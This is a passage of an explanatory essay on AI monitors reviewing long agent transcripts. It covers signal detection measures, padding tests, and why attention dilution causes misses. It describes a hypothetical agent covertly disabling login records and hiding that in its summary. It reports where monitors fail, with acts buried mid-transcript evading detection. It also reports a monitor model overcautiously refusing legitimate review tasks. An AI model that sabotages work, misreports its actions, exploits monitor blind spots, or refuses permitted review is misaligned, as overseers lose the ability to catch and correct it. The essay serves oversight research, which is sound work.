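# Monitoring long AI agent transcripts, and whether vigilance theory applies to AI monitors

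## The transcripts, the reviewers and how misses are counted

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, such as running commands, reading files, editing code or browsing the web, and uses each result to choose the next step. The full record of a run is called a transcript or trajectory. Developers and outside evaluators review transcripts because an agent can do harm while it works, by accident or on purpose. People can read only a small part of them, so other language models, called monitors, do much of the reading and flag or score suspicious behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use monitors while they train, test and deploy AI systems.

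Subtle sabotage is the hardest harm for reviewers to spot. It means deliberately damaging a task or system through steps that each look like ordinary work or an honest mistake.

### What a transcript contains

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual order of messages in a transcript. A system message gives the agent its role, and a user message gives it the task. The agent then writes an assistant message, which can contain private reasoning, a comment and a tool call, such as a request to run a command. The next message contains the tool's output, and the two kinds of message alternate until the run ends.

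Suppose a company asks an agent to fix three failing tests in its billing software. The agent runs the tests, which produce 400 lines of output. It opens the file that handles dates, finds that the code mixes up two time zones, changes four lines and runs the tests again. Two now pass. The third depends on a configuration file, so the agent corrects the time zone there too. In the same edit, it turns off the setting that records failed logins. All the tests now pass, and the agent ends with a summary that covers only the time-zone repair. The transcript is 180 messages long, and the login change is in message 96.

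Message 96 doesn't look alarming by itself, since developers often switch off logging for ordinary reasons. To see the problem, a reviewer has to notice one line in a longer edit, remember that the task in message 2 had nothing to do with logins, and perhaps check that the closing summary doesn't mention the change. Even then, the reviewer may not be able to tell sabotage from a mistake.

A run of 180 messages is modest by current standards. The AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises, and most had between 100 and 800 messages. The agents ran on models released between February 2024 and May 2025. In a shorter account of the same work, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the Institute compares the length of many transcripts to that of a novel.

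Researchers now usually measure transcript length in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, which introduces a tool for reading transcripts, reports that a single one can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens. In ordinary English prose, 500,000 tokens is about 375,000 words, which would take about 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

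Earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens, but monitors now often review transcripts of 500,000 tokens. A good score on those benchmarks therefore doesn't show how well a monitor would do on the longer transcripts. Fitting a transcript into a model's context window (the most text it can take in at one time) is no longer the main obstacle, because some models have windows of more than 800,000 tokens. But a model that can take in the whole transcript may still miss one line in the middle of it.

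### From the recording to a person's judgement

Most of the review discussed here is offline monitoring, in which the reviewer sees the agent's actions after the agent has carried them out. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how frontier AI companies apply it to the agents they use for their own work, including safety research and training new models. Offline monitoring would not have stopped the login change from taking effect, but it could lead someone to reverse the change. How much that helps depends on how long detection took.

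In the billing example, software would save the 180 messages and pass them to a monitor, with an instruction describing the kinds of harm to look for. Martin and Roger (2026) note in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that monitors are typically general-purpose models given such an instruction, without special training for the job. They tested two formats. In one, the model immediately answers 1 or 0, and the transcript's score is the probability the model gave to "1". In the other, the model reasons at length and then gives a score from 0 to 100. In both formats, the operator picks a threshold, and any transcript that scores above it is flagged. Later filters can discard some of the flags. Human reviewers read the remaining flagged transcripts, judge whether the behaviour is a concern and decide what to do about it.

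A harmful transcript can be lost at any of these stages, so the share the whole system catches is the product of the rates at each stage. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful transcripts, the filters keep 90% of those, and the human reviewer recognises 75% of what arrives, the system catches 54%. It can never catch a larger share than the monitor flags. GovAI criticises the companies' published results partly for this reason.

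The monitor may also be untrustworthy. An agent is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. If a copy of the same model reviews a misaligned agent's work, the copy may share those aims and let sabotage pass. Operators can instead use a trusted monitor, which is a model they judge unlikely to be misaligned, often because it is weaker than the agent under review and so presumably less able to plan a deception and keep it up through testing.

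The weaker model has to judge work that it might not be able to do itself. This problem may be partly fixable. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor did better against a strong agent when it could use more computation on each review. It also did better when it could read the agent's written reasoning, and extra computation then helped more. The AI Security Institute wants researchers to work on direct tests of trustedness and on monitors trained in a narrow set of skills. If either succeeds, operators would have less need to rely on weakness as a sign that a model can be trusted.

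Human reviewers don't raise this worry, but they are slow, and the length of a transcript affects them too. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the transcripts of long agent evaluations as too large for experts to review consistently.

### Hits, false positives and what lies behind them

Testers evaluate a reviewer on transcripts they already know to be harmful or harmless. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful transcripts that the reviewer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones flagged. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

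Both rates depend on how well the reviewer can tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones and on how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes each case as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence, which for a transcript could be called suspicion. Harmful transcripts arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because a clumsy honest edit can look worse than careful sabotage. The reviewer flags every transcript that arouses more suspicion than a chosen cut-off.

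Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that harmful and harmless transcripts arouse, in units of standard deviation. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell them apart. The criterion, written c, describes how much evidence the reviewer demands before flagging. It is the distance from the cut-off to the neutral point midway between the two averages. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards letting things pass, and a negative c means a readiness to flag. Both come straight from the hit rate H and the false-positive rate F:

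d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.282 and 5% becomes −1.645.

A reviewer who starts with 90% hits and 5% false positives has a d′ of 2.93 (1.282 + 1.645) and a c of 0.18, which is slightly cautious. If the hit rate later falls to 70%, on longer transcripts or after hours of reading, the explanation depends on how the false positive rate changed over the same period.

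| | Hits | False positives | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, if false positives fall | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Later, if false positives stay level | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |

If false positives fell to 1%, the reviewer tells harmful transcripts from harmless ones almost as well as before but has become more reluctant to flag transcripts. If false positives stayed at 5%, the reviewer has become worse at telling the two apart. In that case, c rises to 0.56 even though the cut-off hasn't moved relative to harmless transcripts. Harmful transcripts now arouse less suspicion, so the neutral point is closer to the harmless group and the cut-off is further above it. A rise in c therefore doesn't by itself show that a reviewer has become more reluctant to flag transcripts.

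The difference matters for the remedy. If the operator lowers the cut-off to restore the 90% hit rate, false positives rise to about 6% for the reviewer with a d′ of 2.85, close to their original rate, but to about 19% for the reviewer with a d′ of 2.17. Quality-control inspectors in factories often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because the inspectors' criterion changes. The remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity.

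If a model gives scores, the operator can plot its hit rate against its false-positive rate at every cut-off. The area under that curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores also let the operator check an assumption behind d′, that suspicion varies equally widely among harmful and harmless cases. Stanislaw and Todorov call that assumption particularly suspect, and the operator can't test it with yes-or-no answers alone.

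*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that if false positives start at or near zero, they have no room to fall, so researchers can't tell growing caution from failing discrimination. Many vigilance experiments have this flaw, and a test of a monitor tuned to raise few false alarms can easily have it too. The number of harmless transcripts also matters. If the false positive rate falls from 5% to 1% in a test with 100 of them, the monitor goes from five false flags to one, which could be luck. With 1,000, it goes from 50 to 10, which is much less likely to be luck.

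Zero flags is worse still, because z has no finite value at 0%. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a page for statistics students, gives a conventional fix of replacing zero with one divided by the number of cases. d′ then depends on the number of cases, so a reviewer with 70% hits and no false positives gets a d′ of 2.85 from 100 harmless transcripts and 3.61 from 1,000. A comparison of d′ between short and long transcripts should therefore use the same number of harmless ones at each length, and enough to produce some false flags.

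### When almost every transcript is harmless

Sabotage is often common in test sets but presumably very rare in real work. Prevalence, the share of reviewed cases that are harmful, strongly affects how likely a flagged case is to be harmful.

Suppose 10 of 100,000 transcripts are harmful, a prevalence of 0.01%. A monitor with an 80% hit rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 8 of the 10 and misses 2. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless transcripts, so less than 1% of the flagged transcripts are harmful. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flagged transcript needs 168 hours to read them all.

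This is a good monitor by the measures above. Its d′ is 3.17, higher than the best d′ of the reviewer in the table. Raising the threshold until false positives drop to 0.1% would reduce the false flags to about 100, but at the same d′ the hit rate would fall to about 53%, and the monitor would find only five of the ten. A monitor can therefore have an excellent AUC over the whole range and still be of little use at the false-positive rates where it has to operate. For this reason, Martin and Roger look only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% when they compare strong monitors, and they give extra weight to the low end.

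Medicine partly solved the same problem decades ago. A 1949 address drew attention to how often radiologists disagreed about the same X-ray, and differing criteria turned out to be part of the cause. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists were then told to read all the images with a lenient criterion and re-examine the positives with a strict one. A monitor followed by filters and a human reviewer operates in much the same way. This approach works only if the lenient pass catches the harmful cases, which is in doubt when transcripts are long.

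### Whether length makes reviewers miss more

In one set of tests, three frontier models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first. Greater reluctance to flag actions can't explain every such result. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that when records of a bank-transfer task were lengthened beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores on average than harmful ones, which corresponds to a d′ below zero.

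People detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a well-documented effect called the vigilance decrement. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since 1948. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that psychologists have attributed it to lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, or both.

The two declines in hit rate look alike, but the decline for people is measured against time on watch, and the decline for models against the amount of text in the input. A person who reads a 500,000-token transcript has to cope with both the hours and the length, while a model has only the length. It is still unknown whether people and models miss things for the same reasons. If they do, breaks, rotation and the other remedies that psychologists have tried on human watchkeepers might work on AI monitors with little change. If they don't, a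 monitor could still miss message 96 even if a team copied those remedies faithfully.

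## Testing whether a model monitor misses more in longer transcripts

The easiest way to test for an effect of length is to sort existing transcripts by length and compare a monitor's hit rates. This comparison is confounded because long transcripts also tend to come from harder tasks and contain more honest mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested language models on ordinary failures rather than sabotage. The models had to find the one step that caused each agent run to fail, and they did worse on longer runs. But longer runs also contained more minor errors that a reviewer could mistake for the critical one. Annotators found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, an average of nearly eight per run.

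Scoring a model on whether it names the exact faulty step can exaggerate the effect further, because longer runs have more steps to choose from and even random guessing would do worse on them. With the method in *DeFA* (2026), a model named the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but in 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Other distortions can make a monitor look better on longer transcripts. When GPT-4.1 mini reviewed transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens, it caught a larger share of agents' deliberate refusals in the longer ones, perhaps because those refusals were easier to recognise.

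METR found no convincing relation between how long a main task takes people and how easily monitors catch an agent doing a side task. But it used only six main tasks, and thinks a larger, more varied set might reveal a relation. To isolate the effect of transcript length, a tester has to keep the harmful act the same and change only the transcript around it.

### Building the test

The tester starts with a set of short transcripts, each containing a known harmful act, in which the monitor catches most of the acts. If the monitor already missed nearly all of them, its catch rate could not fall much further in longer transcripts. The billing run with the disabled login records would be suitable if the monitor usually flags it at its original length of 180 messages.

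Each harmful transcript then needs a harmless twin. Ideally, the tester makes it from the same run by removing the login change and anything later that depends on it. If the twin comes from a separate run, the two can differ in other ways. In *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, Kucukkurt and Elasky paired 550 attack transcripts from an existing benchmark with 550 new harmless ones, generated with the same model (Claude Opus 4.5) on the same 116 tasks. Even so, the harmless runs labelled the input of every shell call "command", while the attack runs labelled it "cmd". All the harmless runs ended with a submission step, but only 78% of the attacks did. A monitor trained on such data could score well using these differences alone, so Kucukkurt and Elasky edited them out.

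They also had to check the supposedly harmless runs, because an agent with no harmful instructions can still do alarming things. They had GPT-5.6 Sol score these runs for suspicion and replaced the 12 with the highest scores. Nine of the 12 had misused a sensitive database key, so replacing them was reasonable, but it also makes monitors look a little better. Kimi K3 later flagged 13 of the harmless runs, a false-positive rate of 2.4%. If the 12 discarded runs had stayed in and Kimi K3 had flagged them all, the rate would have been about 4.5%.

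Next, the tester adds the same padding to both twins, so that any difference between the monitor's two verdicts comes from the act. The padding should be real work by the same sort of agent.

A test has to vary total length and the position of the act separately. If all the padding goes in front, the act is always near the end, and the tester learns nothing about acts in the middle. A simple design would use totals of 100,000, 400,000 and 800,000 tokens and place the act at the start, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, at three quarters and at the end. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, used a grid like this to test guard models, which are small models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They placed harmful samples at five positions in Wikipedia passages, at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the padding safe, they discarded any passage that even one of a set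 of guard models marked as unsafe.

The tester also has to set the false-positive rate. METR does this by giving each monitor the threshold at which it flags 5% of harmless runs. In a length test, the threshold is worth setting in two ways. Keeping the threshold chosen on short transcripts shows what results an operator would get on longer ones after tuning the monitor on short ones. Resetting it at each length shows whether the monitor can still tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

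Both versions need harmless transcripts of every length, because an overall false-positive rate can hide a higher rate on long ones. *TRACE* (2026), which compares two detectors of harmful chatbot responses, reports that on one dataset most of each detector's false positives came from the longest fifth of the harmless responses. An overall rate of 5%, for example, could consist of 1% in each of the four shorter fifths and 21% in the longest.

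Finally, the tester repeats the test with different padding and different acts, and runs each transcript more than once because a model can give different answers to the same input. The number of separate acts matters most. If a monitor catches 16 out of 20 acts at some length and position, its true hit rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

### What frontier models missed

In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger built two sets of padded transcripts. For the first, they took harmless transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added harmful code to one of the agent's commands. The code either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. A reviewer who looked at that command would probably notice the addition.

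For the second, subtler set, Martin and Roger took benchmark transcripts in which a coding agent disables a firewall and added harmless Claude Code transcripts either before them or both before and after.

The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at several levels of reasoning effort. They received a prompt similar to the one Anthropic uses for its automated offline monitoring. The prompt asked whether the transcript contained harmful actions and listed categories such as sabotage, deception and weakening security. Guidance placed after the transcript covered how suspicious to be and which legitimate activities not to flag. The monitor had to begin its reply with "true" or "false".

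The 2- to 30-fold rise in misses mentioned earlier came from the firewall transcripts that began with 800,000 tokens of harmless work. This ratio depends heavily on the monitor's initial miss rate. A monitor that went from missing 1% of acts to missing 30% would miss 30 times as many, while one that went from 40% to 80% would miss only twice as many but lose more of its hits.

All three models also detected the obvious acts much less often in the middle of a long transcript than in a short one, and none caught all of them.

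In both sets, detection was worst when the harmful act was in the middle of the transcript. In the firewall transcripts, adding 500,000 tokens of padding before the original transcript and 100,000 after it cut detection to 5% for a model without extended reasoning. Detection also fell for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, but by far less. In the 5% case, the act came about five-sixths of the way through, so monitors can miss acts that are far from the exact middle. Tests that put all the padding in front therefore probably underestimate the loss in real work, where a harmful act can come at any point.

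More reasoning usually raised the hit rate, but Opus 4.6 left a larger thinking budget unused, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from extra effort on the firewall transcripts with padding in front. Operators who pay for more reasoning should check that the monitor uses it and that it helps with the harms they want to catch.

It is hard to know how well joined transcripts represent real long sessions. In a real session, the surrounding work would probably belong to the same project as the harmful act and resemble it more, which could make the act harder to notice. But the monitor would also have more relevant context for judging the act. Each harmful act in these tests took up only a short stretch of the transcript, and Martin and Roger think acts spread over many steps could be even harder to detect.

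### Failing to notice, or declining to flag

Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure the false-positive rate precisely. They therefore trust comparisons of one model across transcript lengths more than comparisons between models. Even for a single model, hit rates alone can't distinguish lower sensitivity from a higher threshold for flagging.

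The 5% result illustrates the problem. If that monitor flagged 2% of harmless transcripts of the same length, its d′ was 0.41, and it could barely tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones. If it flagged only 0.01% of them, its d′ was 2.07, and lowering its threshold until it flagged 2% would raise its hit rate to about 51%. A tester would need 10,000 harmless transcripts to expect even one false flag at the 0.01% rate. At 600,000 tokens each, that is 6 billion tokens. Asking the monitor for scores instead of true-or-false answers would use fewer tokens, since the tester could move the threshold afterwards and see how many misses became hits.

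The monitor's written explanations can help show whether it overlooked an action or noticed it and judged it acceptable. In METR's tests, GPT-4o reviewed a run in which the agent broke off halfway through a machine-learning task to solve a combinatorics problem. GPT-4o described the run as steady work on the assigned task and gave a zero probability that the agent had done anything else. METR reports that oversights like this were more common on longer tasks. In another run, GPT-4o mentioned that the agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding security weaknesses, but reasoned that this could be part of the task. Clearer instructions or a lower threshold might fix the second miss, but probably not the first. A tester can sort the misses at each transcript length into these two kinds to see which becomes more common as length increases.

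Chen and colleagues did measure both rates at every length, but they used much smaller models and much shorter texts than Martin and Roger. They ran 15 guard models, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. Between 256 and 32,768 words, the share of harmful texts flagged fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless texts passed fell by only 1.3 points. The results varied a good deal between models. The table gives the published rates for four of them, along with d′ calculated from those rates. The last column estimates the hit rate on long texts if the operator lowered the threshold until false positives returned to their short-text level. This estimate assumes that suspicion scores vary equally widely among harmful and harmless texts.

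| Guard model | Hits, short to long | False positives, short to long | d′, short to long | Hits on long texts after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% to 14.5% | 7.9% to 1.8% | 1.83 to 1.05 | 36% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% to 50.3% | 32.8% to 22.2% | 1.84 to 0.77 | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% to 33.5% | 15.3% to 4.8% | 2.19 to 1.24 | 59% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0% to 32.4% | 10.6% to 5.4% | 2.20 to 1.15 | 46% |

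All four models applied a higher threshold for flagging and became worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Resetting the threshold would recover about a quarter to a half of the lost hits. The rest of the loss comes from the models' reduced ability to tell the texts apart.

Among the other guard models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lost only 15 points. At the greatest length, 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of those from one of Nvidia's Nemotron models were in the wrong format and couldn't be used. Chen and colleagues counted these as errors, which is why both models seemed to raise more false alarms on long texts. The kind of padding affected the size of the loss, but detection still fell when Chen and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with program code. With code as padding, six of the guard models went from flagging 84% of harmful texts on average to flagging 49%.

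Guard models learn almost entirely from short texts, so frontier monitors may not lose sensitivity to the same degree. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that lowering the threshold alone would solve the problem.

### Suspicion of harmless transcripts

*Paranoid Monitors*, a 2026 workshop paper by Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, used suspicion scores from 1 to 5 instead of yes-or-no answers. Scores make it possible to see whether harmless transcripts arouse more suspicion as they get longer, as well as whether harmful ones arouse less. The agent's job was to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed each of her friends and pay them. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of violation:

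- a payment to an email address one letter different from the correct one;
- a payment to the wrong person, when the user had named only a role and a file showed who held it;
- a large prohibited transfer split into three smaller ones, with harmless messages in between;
- a payment from a budget that the user had ruled out.

Adding email and file searches to the transcripts produced six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. The violation came at the beginning, middle or end. Each combination of length and position had 20 transcripts, with harmless counterparts that differed only in the violation. Seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families reviewed the transcripts.

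The main measure was the suspicion gap, which is the average score of the harmful transcripts minus the average score of the harmless ones. Unlike d′, it doesn't account for how much the scores vary. A gap of half a point might separate the two groups well if the scores within each group were almost identical, but poorly if they ranged from 1 to 5. However, a gap of zero always means a d′ of zero.

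For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap almost disappeared above 50,000 tokens. It shrank most sharply for the misspelt address and the split transfer. The gap was small even in short transcripts for the wrong recipient and the wrong budget, so it could not shrink much as transcripts got longer.

The monitor's instructions may partly explain those low scores. Under those instructions, actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious unless sensitive information was sent outside or used for some nefarious purpose. A monitor that followed them literally could reasonably have failed to flag a payment from the wrong budget. When the prompt doesn't clearly cover the harm in question, the results of a length test depend on the prompt as much as on the monitor.

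Yang and colleagues call the failure paranoia because, above 30,000 tokens, the harmless versions of transcripts scored higher on average than the versions with violations. The reversal probably doesn't mean much. The two versions differ only in the violation, so a monitor that overlooked it should score both about the same, and the harmless one would sometimes score higher by chance. It matters more that the monitor could no longer separate them. Yang and colleagues suggest that when models lose track of a long record, they default to high suspicion or refuse to judge. The gap between the scores widened again for most violations when one model first extracted the relevant facts for another to judge.

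Transcript length doesn't explain the refusals very well. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge every split-transfer transcript in the four shorter bands, 80% of those between 40,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 87% of those above 50,000. If length were the cause, refusals should have become more common in longer transcripts. The subject is probably the cause, since the monitor often mistook the review for a request to help with money laundering. The results still need to account for refusals. If a tester counts them as passes, the monitor misses nearly all the split transfers, and if the tester silently drops them, the hit rate comes from the few transcripts the monitor judged. Operators could send refusals to a person, but that would quickly become expensive at these rates.

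The padding may also have affected the results. The original transcripts were mostly 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long, so anything longer needed a lot of added material. For the misspelt address, the share of added material rose from 10% in the 20,000 to 30,000 band to 47% in the next band up, and the similarity between the original and padded sequences of actions (1 means identical) fell from 0.90 to 0.53. Harmless transcripts also began to score too high in that next band, so the drop in the monitor's performance could be due to the unusual mixture of actions as well as to length.

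The split-transfer transcripts could help to settle this because they barely drifted. Their similarity to the originals was 0.94 even above 50,000 tokens, yet the gap collapsed for them too. But only 6% of their material was supposedly added, and it is unclear how originals of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens could have grown past 50,000 with so little padding. People who checked some of the transcripts found that the padding hadn't changed whether the actions were safe, but their check couldn't show how much the drift affected the scores.

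### Five models that did not decline

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, September 2026) gave monitors a different kind of task. An assistant serving several customers on one system states a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor has to decide whether it came from another customer's data. The monitor can't tell from a single transcript, because Xu chose equally plausible details for both customers. As expected, monitors that saw only one transcript performed at chance at lengths from 2 to 64 turns.

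The monitors could do the task when they were also given a second run of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block the response if the stated detail differed between the two runs. Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of harmless cases passed, so guessing would score about 50%. Seven models averaged 90.0% on single-turn sessions and 86.3% at 16 turns.

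The average kept falling smoothly as sessions grew to 64 turns, but no individual model followed that pattern. Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) lost up to 39 percentage points between 2 and 64 turns. The other five (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model) stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short sessions didn't predict which two would fail. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether those two blocked too much or too little, since a monitor that blocks everything and one that passes everything both score 50%.

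The five stable models are good evidence that a longer input doesn't harm every monitor on every task. They are weaker evidence about agent transcripts of 500,000 tokens, because Xu's sessions were synthetic, 64 turns is not many for an agent, and the rule specified exactly what the monitors should compare.

### How the results fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from where each test put the threshold. Suppose a monitor gives short harmless transcripts an average score of 1.5 and short harmful ones an average of 4, and that in long transcripts both averages move to about 3. An operator who flags scores of 3.5 and above will see the monitor start to miss harmful acts, while the same shift will give an operator who flags 2.5 and above many false positives and hardly any new misses.

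Martin and Roger tuned their prompts to keep false positives rare, so a loss of sensitivity would appear mostly as missed acts. Yang and colleagues set no threshold and compared average scores, which could rise for harmless transcripts as easily as fall for harmful ones. The two papers may have found much the same weakness, but they used different models and tasks, so confirming this would require scores from the same monitor on both sets of transcripts.

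The difference from Xu's results is probably due in large part to the task. Comparing one stated detail in two runs requires a monitor to find two known items and apply a rule, while reviewing an agent's work for sabotage requires it to judge whether anything in the whole record is wrong, without knowing in advance what that would look like. A monitor that remains stable on the first task as transcripts get longer could still get worse at the second. An operator therefore needs to test the effect of transcript length using the actual monitor, prompt and threshold, and the kinds of harm the monitor is meant to find.

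Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear to be the newest monitors with published results from this kind of padding test. Kucukkurt and Elasky tested newer monitors but didn't vary the transcript length. Kimi K3 caught 85.8% of the attacks with 2.4% false positives, a d′ of 3.05. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 92.5% but flagged 31.5% of the harmless runs, a d′ of 1.92. The harmless runs averaged about 31,000 characters of tool use, or perhaps 8,000 tokens, about a hundredth of the longest padding that Martin and Roger used. The 550 pairs of attacks and matched harmless runs would be a good starting point for a length test of newer monitors, since they only need padding.

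## Why language models overlook things in long inputs

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that combine information from different parts of a text through an operation called attention. Attention has a weakness on long inputs that can be shown with simple arithmetic. This weakness explains some of what models miss, but researchers have also linked failures to the position and wording of the evidence, the text around it and the model's training.

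### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens. A head computes a query for the token it is updating, and a key and a value for every token it can draw on. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score, which is high when the two match. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values. In chat models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

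The function that turns scores into weights is called softmax. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all the tokens. Suppose a monitor has read the billing transcript and is about to write its verdict. One head gives a token in the line that turns off the login records a score 10 points above the scores of n other tokens, which are all equal. The weight of the relevant token is then

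e^10 / (e^10 + n)

The line's attention weight falls from 69% to 2.7% when the number of other tokens grows from 10,000 to 800,000, even though the line and its score stay the same. This effect is called attention dilution.

A gap of 10 is larger than is typical in some real models. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average gap was 5.7 and the largest was 14.8. At a gap of 5.7, a single token could get at most about 7% of the weight among 4,000 others and 0.04% among 800,000. At 14.8, it could get up to 77% among 800,000.

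Veličković and colleagues also proved that if scores stay within fixed limits, every token's weight must eventually shrink towards zero as the input grows. But the proof doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to make mistakes. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the gap needed to maintain a token's weight grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so a fairly small increase in the gap makes up for a very large increase in length. In the example above, raising the gap from 10 to 14.4 would restore the 69% weight at 800,000 tokens.

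Real models also have many heads and layers, so one head can have a much larger gap than another, and an early layer can pick out information that later layers pass on. Developers can multiply the scores by a factor that grows with length, although *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor for all heads isn't enough, because different heads need different corrections. They can also replace softmax with a function that gives irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Kimi K3 has a newer attention design, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) says researchers still have to measure its benefit at full length.

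### How much dilution explains

Chen and colleagues found that guard models flagged far fewer harmful texts when Wikipedia passages surrounded them. They looked for dilution in six of those models by measuring the share of attention that went from the point of decision to the harmful text. As inputs grew 128-fold, that share fell by a factor of only three to five, a much milder dilution than the growth in length might suggest.

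They then filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text, so nothing diluted it. The average hit rate still fell from 85% to 68% between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 76% to 25% with Wikipedia padding. This suggests that dilution caused most, but not all, of the loss, although thousands of words of repeated text are an unusual input to classify.

A more direct test was to increase the attention to the harmful text in the 5% of heads that most reliably picked it out. Multiplying it by eight raised the hit rate by 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads did not help. Removing everything except the harmful text raised the hit rate by 22 points. Low attention in those heads therefore contributed to the misses, but increasing it helped less than a third as much as removing the surrounding text.

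Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues studied dilution at much greater lengths in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They trained a small model, BlockSearch, to read a collection of short documents and name the one that answered a question. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, or about a million tokens, the model's accuracy on one set of web-search questions fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. In the layer where the model settled on its answer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1%.

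With 5,000 documents, at least one attention head in that layer still ranked the correct document first for 33% of the questions, but the combined scores of all the heads did so for only 6%. By 10,000 documents, most of the signal in individual heads had disappeared too.

In the same paper, Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the web-search questions as the document collection grew. A conventional search system fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%, even though it compares each document with the question separately and so can't be affected by the length of a combined input. It did worse because a larger collection contains more documents that look like the right answer, which could also explain most of Gemini's decline.

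On a different set of questions, HotpotQA, the search system's accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%, while BlockSearch's fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. When Gollapudi and colleagues limited BlockSearch's later layers to the 256 most promising documents, its accuracy at 10,000 documents rose to 78.5%. Here, the number of documents competing for attention does seem to have been the problem.

### Failing to use evidence the model can find

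*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports results that dilution can't explain. The researchers took short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge and inserted unrelated essays between the information and the question. Separately, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24.2%.

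Accuracy also dropped when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, and even when they blocked all attention to the padding. With the padding blocked, the model spread its attention over the same tokens as in the short version, and only the distance between the information and the question had changed. The likely cause is the way models represent position, which affects attention scores. Training may not have prepared models to handle long distances.

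Larger models were often less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, 1 point on general knowledge and nothing on simple sums, while a Gemini model gained 6 points on the maths. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how much a current monitor would lose. The experiment is still relevant to diagnosing a monitor's misses, because a monitor that can quote message 96 on request may fail to consider it in its verdict.

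### Position in the input

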